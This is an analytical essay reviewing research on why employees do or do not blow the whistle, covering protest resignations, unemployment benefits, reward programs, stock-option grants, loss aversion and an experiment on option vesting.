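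In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck compared officials who resigned quietly with those who resigned and protested publicly. They identified 389 senior American officials who resigned by choice between 1900 and 1970, excluding those who probably left because of age or health. Herz reports in the Foreign Service Journal that 355 of the 389 (91.3 percent) left without public protest. In Britain, 42 of 78 comparable resigners protested publicly.

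The study attributes the difference between the two countries to how much protesting harmed a resigner's later career. In the United States, 73 of the 355 silent resigners (20.6 percent) later returned to a federal post at least as senior, compared with only one of the 34 protesters. In Britain, 19 of the 42 protesters (45.2 percent) and 15 of the 36 silent resigners (41.7 percent) returned. The American rate for protesters is based on a single return, and some protesters may not have wanted to come back. Still, the figures suggest that public criticism ended many American careers in government and did little harm to British ones.

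Weisband and Franck's sample consisted of people with good prospects, many of them from business and law. They could probably afford to leave, and nearly all of them left quietly. This is consistent with the idea that easy exit encourages departure more than dissent, although the study didn't compare them with poorer officials. British ministers had an advantage that money doesn't supply, because they returned to ordinary seats in Parliament, where they still had an audience and a political career. American appointees usually had neither.

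The authors wrote that an official who saw serious wrongdoing might be justified in staying to limit the damage, or could resign and protest. They thought silent resignation, "the buying of a separate peace", might be the least defensible course. Herz replied that an official may dislike a policy without being certain that it is evil. Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, makes a stronger objection to protest resignations by military officers, who can already advise their civilian leaders privately. He argues that the country would very rarely gain from a public crisis between officers and those leaders.

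Public resignations have since become easier to find. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than a hundred principled resignations by federal officials in the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, found 72 public resignations in the early months of the second. These included 21 technologists who resigned in a single letter, so none of them had to protest alone. Both counts include career staff, and neither shows how many others left silently, so they can't establish that the share of resigners who protest has risen.

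Silent departures are hard for outsiders to interpret. When Charles Frankel, an assistant secretary of state, resigned in 1967, his letter said only that he wanted to return to private life. According to *Official Resigns in Dismay*, his associates told reporters that he was dismayed by the Vietnam War, but even more by Congress's refusal to fund educational and cultural attachés.

People who leave silently can also speak out later. Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts that Defense Secretary James Mattis resigned in late 2018 over disagreements with President Trump, then refrained from criticizing him publicly until June 2020. A departing employee who owns shares has a financial reason to wait, at least until she has sold them.

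## Field evidence on reporting when losing a job costs less

Richer employees differ from poorer ones in more than their savings, so changes in unemployment insurance provide a better test of whether a financial cushion makes people more willing to report wrongdoing than comparing the two groups does. The insurance replaces part of a worker's wages after she loses her job, and she has no control over when her state raises or cuts benefits. If fear of losing income keeps people quiet, more of them should speak up when benefits rise.

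Savings can support people who quit, whereas American unemployment insurance normally pays only those whose employers dismiss them. Higher benefits therefore make speaking out safer without making it much easier for critics to resign instead, as Femi did in the earlier example once he had savings.

### Safety complaints after benefits rise

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used large increases in unemployment benefits as a natural experiment, a change outside people's control that researchers can treat much like an experiment. They looked at how many safety complaints employees at individual facilities filed with the regulator. In a design like this, workplaces where benefits haven't changed indicate what would have happened without the increases.

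Employees filed more complaints when benefits rose, and violations and penalties increased too. This suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly trivial, since inspectors would have found little to penalize if they were groundless.

The effects appeared mainly at firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos considered retaliation more likely. The earlier model predicts this pattern, because a better safety net doesn't affect reporting at a firm that never retaliates. The pattern also makes some other explanations less plausible. If the effects came from stronger unions encouraging complaints in states that raised benefits, for example, they should have appeared at well-run firms too.

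Sussek (2023), in *Minority Whistleblowers*, points out that earlier research, including this study, relied on public records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which contain only complaints tied to enforcement. These records overrepresent severe cases, and a rise in recorded complaints could partly reflect more inspection activity.

Using the full set of OSHA complaints, Sussek found that people's willingness to report can change without any change in their finances. During Pride Month, complaints rose in counties with weak legal protection for LGBTQ+ employees relative to counties with strong protection. In a survey experiment, LGBTQ+ respondents were more willing to report misconduct in June than in April, and less worried about retaliation and their reputations. Employees may also stay quiet for reasons that a larger financial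 cushion wouldn't address. According to Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, employees often don't know that regulators' whistleblowing programs exist, or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip.

### Harassment charges after benefits fall

In anonymous surveys, at least 1 in 28 American workers report experiencing sexual harassment at work in a given year, but only 1 in 11,000 file a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces anti-discrimination law. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines whether fear of losing a job explains part of the gap. The fear is realistic, because more than 43 percent of the charges in the paper's data involved a retaliatory firing.

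In a slightly simplified version of their model, a victim files a charge when:

c × g + (1 − r) × c × a ≥ r × (w − a − V)

Here a is the severity of the harassment in money terms, c is the chance that her complaint succeeds, and g is the compensation she would then receive. r is the chance that her employer fires her for complaining, and w is her wage. V is what she can expect after losing the job, a mixture of the wage at a new job and unemployment benefits. The left side is her gain from reporting, including an end to the harassment if she keeps her job, and the right side is her expected loss from a retaliatory firing.

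More severe harassment makes a complaint more likely to succeed and increases the compensation, so each victim reports only if the harassment is severe enough. Lower unemployment benefits leave her worse off if she loses her job, so the harassment has to be more severe before she reports it.

North Carolina provided a test in July 2013 when, with its unemployment fund close to insolvency, it cut the maximum benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. Together these changes halved the most a person could receive from the state, from about $14,000 to $7,000. A hypothetical worker earns $1,100 a week and would have an even chance of finding an equally good job if fired. Leaving aside the harassment itself, the lower weekly benefit raises her average loss from dismissal from about $283 to $375 a week, an increase of about a third.

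Nobody can count the charges that victims decided not to file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of the charges that were filed. The EEOC treats a charge as having merit if the employer settles, the victim withdraws it after receiving some compensation, or investigators find reasonable cause. If victims file only the worst cases, the share of charges with merit should rise.

In North Carolina, that share was about 21 percent before the cut. It then rose by 7 percentage points relative to other Southern states and stayed high for the next two years. Measured against a weighted mix of states with similar labor markets, the rise was more than 8 points. Georgia, which made a smaller cut, showed a similar pattern, but results from the other states that shortened their benefits were less consistent.

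North Carolina workers filed 778 harassment charges after the reform. Dahl and Knepper estimate that it would have taken at least 307 more to return the share of charges with merit to its earlier level. This estimate is low because it assumes that none of the missing charges had merit. They also calculate that each $1,000 cut in maximum benefits increased underreporting by about 4 percent.

Unemployment had a much smaller effect. Using all charges filed between 2000 and 2016, they found that each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state and industry raised the share with merit by 0.5 to 0.7 percent. Their statewide estimates suggest that the rise in national unemployment from 4.5 to 10 percent during the Great Recession would have added at most about 1.5 percentage points to that share.

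The study's main weakness is that the number of charges in North Carolina did not noticeably fall. Dahl and Knepper argue that this is because employers who expect victims to stay silent allow more and worse harassment, some of it bad enough that victims report it anyway. National data support this explanation, since Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose steeply during the Great Recession while formal charges barely changed. But some of those searches probably came from managers or people preparing training courses, and national data can't show what happened in any one state.

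Employers' behavior may also explain why benefits affected the number of safety complaints but not of harassment charges. A supervisor can start behaving worse within weeks, whereas few employers would remove machine guards because benefits had fallen. Sussek notes that safety investments are costly and long-lasting, so hazards change slowly. A change in the number of safety complaints is therefore more likely to reflect a change in employees' willingness to report.

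### Insurance against loss and payment for speaking

Insurance pays an insider if her employer retaliates, so in the earlier model it reduces her expected loss from speaking. A reward pays her if her disclosure succeeds, so it adds to B, the value of speaking.

The largest body of evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a US law of 1863 that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government. A successful whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the suit, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied 5,138 of these suits, filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely payout in their regions. A 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount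 in the original complaint.

Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating them, and a slightly larger share ended in settlement, so the higher rewards do not seem to have attracted mainly baseless claims. Whistleblowers also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing. In *Whistleblowing*, a review of the field, Bigus and Momsen (2023) report that most laboratory studies also find that rewards encourage reporting.

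In the court filings that Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of the employee whistleblowers said their employers had fired them, about 16 percent described harassment and 21 percent reported no retaliation. In the years after the suit, whistleblowers' incomes were as much as 8.6 percent, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues. This estimate is rough because it uses the median income of each person's neighborhood. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for 21 years, but this is an average. Fewer than 30 percent of suits ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers probably received nothing.

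Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) were more pessimistic after studying 216 fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and thought it surprising that any employees talked. As Dey and colleagues report, employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than any other group. The media and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. Of 17 employee whistleblowers whose careers the study examined, 82 percent lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. Journalists who broke fraud stories, by contrast, tended to find better jobs than comparable colleagues.

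British whistleblowers seem to have fared worse than those who sued under the False Claims Act. Bigus and Momsen describe a study by Kenny and Fotaki of 92 people, of whom 63 percent were dismissed and another 28 percent resigned. Those dismissed were out of work for an average of 3.5 years. Estimates of the chance of dismissal range from 20 to 30 percent (Beri and Baker) to almost two-thirds (Kenny and Fotaki).

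A reward can also be large enough to matter to someone rich. In 2023 the SEC gave a single whistleblower $279 million, far more than Ana, the engineer with up to $4.1 million at stake, could lose by speaking. But these programs pay a share of the money the government collects, so an insider gets nothing for revealing a danger that breaks no law or leads to no fine. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, covers lost wages whatever the employee disclosed, provided she qualifies for benefits.

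### Fear of retaliation in a national survey

The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) drew on a 2011 survey of American employees, in which 45 percent said they had recently seen misconduct. About 65 percent of those witnesses reported it. According to Posner's summary of the results, *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?*, 74 percent of people who did not fear retaliation for questioning management reported misconduct, compared with 51 percent of those who did.

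It's unclear how much of this gap of 23 percentage points is due to fear itself. Fearful employees may work for worse managers, who also ignore complaints, and people who have reported something without suffering for it may be less afraid as a result. The survey found an almost identical gap when it compared employees by influence. Of those who thought they had influence at work, 76 percent reported, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't think so. Influence may protect people from retaliation, but it also gives them reason to think someone will listen.

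Only about 5 percent of employees said that money would motivate them to report outside the company. Among people whose pay had fallen in the previous two years, 13 percent said they would go to the government only if they had a chance of a substantial reward. The difference fits the idea that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less, but a pay cut could also give someone a grudge against her employer. Both figures are based on what people thought they would do, and only 2 percent of the employees had actually reported misconduct outside the company.

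### From wage earners to multimillionaires

In the earlier model, an unemployment benefit has the same effect as converting part of an employee's stake into secure wealth. If dismissal would cost a factory worker $30,000 in wages and insurance would replace $14,000 of that, she risks $16,000 and the other $14,000 is secure. An insider who sells shares and puts the money in a savings account also converts part of her stake into secure wealth. The evidence from safety complaints is therefore a reason to expect that selling shares makes insiders somewhat more willing to speak out.

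However, the amounts would have to be much larger. With logarithmic utility, the effect depends on the size of the converted sum relative to the person's existing secure wealth. The table ignores tax and assumes that the factory worker has $20,000 in savings.

| Insider | Secure wealth | Reduction in utility lost to retaliation from a $14,000 benefit | Amount of stake to convert for the same effect as the factory worker's benefit |
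|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | $20,000 | 0.53 | $14,000 |
| Ana | $650,000 | 0.02 | $455,000 |
| Ben | $1 million | 0.01 | $700,000 |
| Dev | $20 million | 0.0007 | $14 million |

Tender offers and stock market listings can produce sums like these, so the comparison has some basis. But it assumes that people think about $14 million of shares the way a factory worker thinks about her rent, and none of the studies of benefits or rewards can test that assumption.

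Salary is also a small part of what a rich insider could lose. Ana's $300,000 salary is about 7 percent of her stake, and nearly all the rest is shares. Bigus and Momsen cite research showing that a company's share price falls by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market in the week after a whistleblowing announcement, and by 7.3 percent when the allegation concerns manipulated earnings. If Ana's company were listed, falls of that size would cost her about $106,000 and $277,000 on paper. Losing unvested shares would be far more serious, and research on stock option grants tests the effect of such a loss more directly than research on wages can.

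People fear some forms of retaliation for reasons that have little to do with pay. Dahl and Knepper cite a study of a federal immigration enforcement program that made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions. Injury rates then rose. Higher unemployment benefits would have done little to reassure someone who feared deportation. A wealthy insider might similarly fear a lawsuit or the loss of her professional reputation.

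Wage earners who complain about safety or harassment are often trying to protect themselves as well as others. In Dahl and Knepper's model, an end to the harassment is part of what the victim gains by reporting it. An insider who warns about a danger to the public may gain nothing personally, so making her more secure would change her decision only if she already cared enough to be close to speaking out.

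Bigus and Momsen cite an early study by Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, which found that organizations were more likely to retaliate against whistleblowers they valued more, for instance for their experience or education. This is evidence against the idea that scarce skills protect a critic from dismissal.

The False Claims Act suits offer a little evidence on senior staff, who are usually richer. Dey and colleagues found that rank-and-file employees filed about 59 percent of the suits, middle managers 27 percent and upper managers 4 percent. The financial losses fell mainly on the rank and file, so fear of lost income should have deterred senior people less. But companies have few upper managers, and some of them may have approved the fraud. The 4 percent could therefore mean that upper managers are reluctant to report, or they could be more willing than the figure suggests.

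## Company records on stock options and employee silence

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether a stake in the company keeps employees quiet. They studied the stock options given to ordinary staff at companies whose shareholders had sued them over false financial reports. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, which makes the options more valuable.

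The accused companies granted more options while they were allegedly misreporting. Those that granted the most were less likely to have an employee blow the whistle.

### Option grants at companies accused of misreporting

The data cover 784 lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. Call and colleagues also compared the accused companies' grants with their own grants in other years.

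The researchers measured each year's grants to rank-and-file staff as a percentage of the company's outstanding shares. These averages come from ProMarket's account of a talk by Call.

| Companies | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as a share of outstanding stock |
|---|---|
| Not accused of misreporting | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
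| Accused, after it ended | 1.67% |
| Accused, during it, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Accused, during it, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, wrote that companies granted 14 percent more options while misreporting than companies not accused of wrongdoing, but the averages imply a gap of 54 percent. The accused companies' grants rose by about 15 percent from their own earlier level, so the 14 percent may refer to that comparison, or to one that adjusts for other differences between companies. News reports also said that grants fell 32 percent after the misreporting ended, which is close to the 33 percent that the averages imply. They reported that companies without a whistleblower granted 78 percent more than those with one, which matches the averages exactly.

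The average for all accused companies during the misreporting, 2.49 percent, is higher than both the average for companies with a whistleblower and the average for those without one. That is impossible if all three averages cover the same companies and years, so the samples must differ somewhat.

An employee deciding whether to speak up would presumably consider all the stock options she holds, not just the latest grant. Posner (2016) reports that employees held options on an average of 6.14 percent of the company's stock at accused companies without a whistleblower, compared with 3.47 percent at those with one.

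These percentages describe a whole workforce. Options on 2 percent of a company are worth far more to each employee if 500 people share them than if 50,000 do. The percentages also don't include what else an employee owns. Ben and Carla each had $2 million at stake, so they would look identical in such data, even though Ben had $1 million in savings and Carla had $20 million. Generous grants can also create secure wealth, because some employees will have exercised earlier options and sold the shares. The study therefore tests whether a stake in the company is associated with silence, not whether rich employees are quieter than poor ones.

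### Why managers grant options and why employees stay quiet

Call and colleagues suggest that managers use stock options to buy employees' silence, and argue that options keep employees quiet. Either claim could be true without the other. Managers might try to buy silence and fail, or options might silence employees at a company whose managers only wanted to keep good engineers from leaving.

The evidence about managers' motives comes mostly from timing. Grants rose during the misreporting and then fell below their earlier level, as they might if managers no longer needed employees' silence. But grants may also have fallen because few employees wanted options on the shares of a disgraced company. American companies also generally cut back on options in the mid-2000s, when new accounting rules made them record the cost as an expense. And granting options to the whole staff is a wasteful way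 to buy silence, since most employees know nothing about the false accounts. In Friebel and Guriev's model, the chief executive pays only the manager who can expose him.

The evidence about employees comes from comparing accused companies with and without whistleblowers. Morris reports that only about 10 percent of the companies had a whistleblower, which would be around 66 of the 663.

Differences between industries could produce the same pattern. The study counted False Claims Act suits, which concern fraud against the government, as whistleblowing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 percent in other industries. If health care companies also grant fewer options than software companies, which seems likely, companies with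 whistleblowers would have smaller grants even if options had no effect on whistleblowing. The 78 percent figure is a ratio of averages and doesn't adjust for industry.

It is also hard to establish who exposed a fraud. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study, 37 percent concealed their identity, and the researchers acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others credited in the study. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, because the scandal was already emerging when her role became known. A researcher who credited Watkins would count Enron as a company with an employee whistleblower.

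Finally, the sample includes only companies that got caught, so it would omit any company where options kept every witness quiet and nobody else noticed the fraud.

### Sloan's objection and a later test

In a response in the same issue of the journal, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. Posner notes that Call and colleagues had also described it as circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees spoke or stayed silent. Rajgopal was less cautious in Columbia's announcement, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

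*Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) describes two of Sloan's alternative explanations for how option grants and misreporting can rise together without anyone intending to buy silence. A company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options to save money and also manipulate its earnings to look healthier. Or a company may inflate its share price first and then pay staff in options because its overvalued stock makes them cheap.

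These explanations weaken the claim about managers' motives more than the claim about employees. They don't directly explain why, among companies all accused of misreporting, those with whistleblowers had granted fewer options. A critic would need another explanation for that, such as differences between industries.

Holderness and colleagues tested both alternatives on a related question. Using 9,508 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2016, they found that companies whose ordinary staff held more options managed their earnings more, making their results look better in ways that could mislead investors. These companies relied more on business decisions than on accounting judgments. For example, they sold on overly generous credit or made more goods than they needed, which spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units and makes each unit appear cheaper to produce.

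Neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued shares explained this result. The tests did find some evidence that cash shortages affect how many options a company grants in a given year, which supports part of Sloan's argument. But the study measured earnings management rather than whistleblowing, and it could not separate what staff did on their own from what executives told them to do.

If options do encourage staff to help inflate results, they may indirectly keep those staff silent. A sales manager who approved bad credit to meet a target would expose her own conduct by reporting the company. Ercole's model of hospital colleagues includes the same deterrent.

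These records give little support to Hannes's theory that options turn employees into monitors. Dyck and colleagues tested whether people with a financial interest in a company's shares, or those who work on their behalf, were especially likely to expose fraud. They found no significant effect, even when they added employees of companies with large option holdings to the group. The test was weak because it combined those employees with shareholders, analysts and auditors. The holdings were also modest. Dyck and colleagues classed them as large if a company's employees held more than $6,699 in options on average, and three-quarters of companies were below that threshold. Someone with millions at stake might behave quite differently.

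*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* belongs to a line of experiments that avoid some of these problems by varying what people own.

### Accountants with fixed and variable pay

*Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024) used records of what individual accountants earned. The data came from 384 listed American companies between 2000 and 2004, according to the researchers' own summary, *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Companies that paid their accountants more tended to publish more reliable financial reports. There was also some evidence that reports were less reliable where more of the accountants' pay depended on earnings or the share price. Both patterns were stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from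 misreporting.

The harm from variable pay fits Call and colleagues' account of options, but the benefit of high pay is harder to interpret. In *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023), Armstrong says that the prospect of losing extra income over a career can outweigh what an employee gains by ignoring misreporting. By this explanation, well-paid accountants are careful because they depend on their jobs, not because they could manage without them. Accountants can often act on that caution by correcting an entry without accusing anyone, but an insider who has to go to a regulator may lose her job for doing so.

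Companies may also get better accountants by paying more. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that tightened reporting rules after the Enron scandal, allows a partial test of this because it forced companies with poor accounts to improve them. Reporting improved most where accountants' pay rose most. But the companies with weaker accounts also hired more accountants, which may explain some of the improvement.

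### What disclosure does to a large holding

The share price falls applied earlier to Ana's holding come from a 2010 study by Robert Bowen, Call and Rajgopal. They measured returns over five days and found an average fall of 2.8 percent, or 7.3 percent in cases of manipulated earnings. Dyck and colleagues found a much larger fall, averaging 20 percent relative to the market, in the two days around the first exposure of a fraud.

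The two studies selected their cases differently. Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits, which lawyers tend to file after a share price drops, so their method favors cases with large price drops. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Their 20 percent includes frauds exposed by journalists, regulators and others as well as employees. Bowen and his co-authors included complaints to OSHA, some of which were probably baseless.

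Options magnify these losses. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share at $80 when it trades at $100. She would gain $20 by exercising it now. If the price fell to $80, she would gain nothing, while someone who owned the share would lose only a fifth of its value. The table applies the measured falls to Dev's $40 million stake, first as shares and then as options like these, valued only at what he would gain by exercising them immediately.

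| Fall in share price | Loss on $40 million of shares | Loss on $40 million of options |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | $1.1 million | $5.6 million |
| 7.3% | $2.9 million | $14.6 million |
| 20% | $8 million | $40 million |

If Dev has logarithmic utility and $20 million in savings, losing $8 million of shares would be as bad as a 13 percent chance of losing the whole stake. A 2.8 percent fall in the share price would be as bad as a less than 2 percent chance of that loss. But the market's reaction could strongly deter someone who holds options.

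These figures overstate the cost of speaking if the truth would have come out anyway. They may also be a poor guide to the cost of warning about danger. When a company's accounts are false, investors have been paying too much for its past performance, but a warning about a product lowers the share price only if investors believe it will reduce future profits.

In principle, an insider could protect herself by selling her company's shares short, a bet that pays off when the price falls. Dyck and colleagues describe Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who tried this until he realized he was breaking insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, who didn't pay him, and to a newspaper, which refused to pay. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract.

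### Analysts and auditors who exposed fraud

Financial analysts are not insiders in the sense used here, but Dyck and colleagues' evidence on them is relevant to how status and dependence affect whistleblowing. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud were on *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of "All Stars", compared with 9.8 percent of other analysts covering the same companies. All Stars earn the highest salaries in their profession. Dyck and colleagues infer that successful analysts worry less about a company's reaction. But their reputation may matter more than their money, because investors are more likely to believe an accusation from a famous analyst.

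Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Of those who exposed a fraud, 50 percent lost the client within about a year. The rate was 14 to 15 percent for auditors who had not exposed their client's fraud, and about 5 percent for auditors of large companies in general. Exposing fraud did not significantly help auditors win new clients.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the proportion of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent. Sarbanes-Oxley had transferred the power to hire and fire auditors from management to independent directors and banned audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Auditors may have become bolder because they depended less on management. But a new auditing standard had also given them more responsibility for finding fraud, and Dyck and colleagues emphasize that explanation. Sarbanes-Oxley also gave employees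 new protection for whistleblowing, but the study found no evidence that this protection had any effect.

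## Experiments on loss aversion, equity stakes and reporting

Call and colleagues could measure how many options a company granted, but not whether its employees already thought of the options' value as theirs. This makes no difference in the earlier utility model, where only a person's final wealth matters. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, the level of wealth they treat as already theirs.

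### Losing a grant or failing to gain one

A common version of the theory gives a change in wealth of x this value:

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for a loss

A loss matters λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is the loss aversion coefficient. If α is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

Suppose Gita and Hugo each have an unvested grant worth $2 million. Gita already counts the money as hers, while Hugo thinks of it as a bonus he might get. In the table, λ is set to 2 and α to 1, and value is measured in millions of dollars gained.

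| Employee | Value of keeping the grant | Value of losing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, who counts the grant as hers | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Hugo, who does not | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If speaking out carries a 25 percent chance of losing the grant, Gita will speak only if doing so is worth as much to her as gaining $1 million, while Hugo will speak if it is worth as much to him as gaining $500,000.

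This calculation does not include savings, so Ben and Carla, who had equal stakes but very different savings, would feel the same loss. If loss aversion is what keeps people quiet, secure wealth may embolden them much less than the utility model predicts.

The reference point can also move. *When a Gain Becomes a Loss*, a paper about savings accounts, suggests that people may compare their wealth with what they expect to have, so that a smaller gain than expected feels like a loss. Ana, the engineer with 38,000 shares, could react this way after the share price doubles from $100 to $200. Suppose criticizing the company would then bring the price down to $150. Her holding would fall by $1.9 million, though it would still be worth $1.9 million more than before the price rose. If she has come to think of her shares as worth $200 each, she would experience the fall as a loss, and it would feel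 twice as large as if she still thought of them as worth $100 each and saw it as a gain given up.

### Estimates of loss aversion

A coefficient of 2 is close to the average in published research. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Economists have often used an older figure of 2.25. Brown and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft that this figure came from 25 graduate students choosing between lotteries without real money at stake. In the same draft, they found that estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than in published ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

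In *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) reanalyzed the original data behind 19 estimates using a single model and found a much lower average of 1.31. Only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, went further and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. Gal's doubts began when he ran a well-known experiment as a Stanford student in 2003, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). He got the usual result, that people who own a mug value it more than people who don't. But his participants hardly seemed to care about the mugs, and he began to suspect that mostly inertia made them reluctant to trade. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*,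 replied that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion, though they thought the broader message worthwhile.

If loss aversion keeps insiders quiet about wrongdoing, those with larger grants should be quieter. But if the cause is inertia, many would say nothing even if they held no shares, because silence requires no action.

### Rich people and large sums

Critics also argued that the sums in many experiments were large for students, who might have refused the gambles out of ordinary risk aversion. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) tested this with surveys that included more than 3,000 people worth over $1 million. Only 22 percent of the millionaires would accept a coin flip that might win them $100 or lose them $50, and their median loss aversion coefficient was 2. Millionaires can easily afford to lose $50, so diminishing marginal utility can't explain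 why most of them refused.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that Mrkva and colleagues' method exaggerated loss aversion. Mrkva and colleagues offered a gain of $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, in ascending order, and calculated each person's coefficient by dividing the gain by the smallest loss she refused. No loss was larger than the gain, so random answers would produce an average coefficient of 3.47. When Zeif and Yechiam used losses both smaller and larger than the gain, in random order, about half of the participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. Across five such studies with 2,001 participants, loss aversion was absent for small sums. The average coefficient was 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 for sums around $100.

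These results don't settle how a wealthy insider would behave. The evidence on millionaires comes from the method that Zeif and Yechiam criticize, and their own experiments did not single out rich people. The rise from $40 to $100 suggests that loss aversion is stronger for larger sums, but extending that trend to $2 million would be a guess. People also have ordinary reasons to fear losing that much. Someone like Carla would be a clearer test, because the utility model predicts she would be much bolder than Ben, while loss aversion alone predicts she would be just as cautious.

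Loss aversion also varies widely between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In one sample, 60 percent accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28 percent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results guessed about 30 percent for both groups.

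Highly paid technical staff probably resemble the students more than the general public. Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people who did well on tests of reasoning, and only 31 percent of college-educated adults under 35 were loss tolerant. Loss-tolerant people also had fewer financial assets. But Mrkva and colleagues found slightly less loss aversion among younger and more educated people, so the two studies give conflicting predictions for young engineers with advanced degrees.

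### An experiment with vesting dates and option prices

Experiments on equity mostly use hypothetical situations because researchers can't easily put large amounts of people's own money at risk. In *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a working paper, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had recently received stock options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that his superior is inflating the company's earnings by recording expenses as assets. Options make up about 80 percent of the department manager's yearly pay.

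The researchers randomly varied two features of the options. A quarter of the options became available either the next day or in four years. The company's shares traded at $30, and the options allowed the manager to buy them at either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them not worth exercising. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

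| When the first options vest | Right to buy at $20 | Right to buy at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

Participants were most willing to report when the options were valuable and about to vest. If fear of losing a valuable grant keeps people quiet, this group should have been among the least willing.

Scheetz and colleagues explain the pattern with construal level theory, which holds that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about distant ones. On this account, a manager about to receive valuable options sees clearly what the fraud could cost her, while one with distant and worthless options thinks about what is right. Managers in the other two groups see neither their possible losses nor the ethical question clearly.

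The evidence for this is weak. The averages differ by at most 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make a difference in the predicted direction look more certain. By the usual two-sided standard, a pattern at least this strong would appear about 7 percent of the time if the options had no effect, or about 2 percent after adjusting for participants' experience, self-interest and tendency to give flattering answers. People with distant and worthless options were not significantly more willing to report than the groups with mixed conditions.

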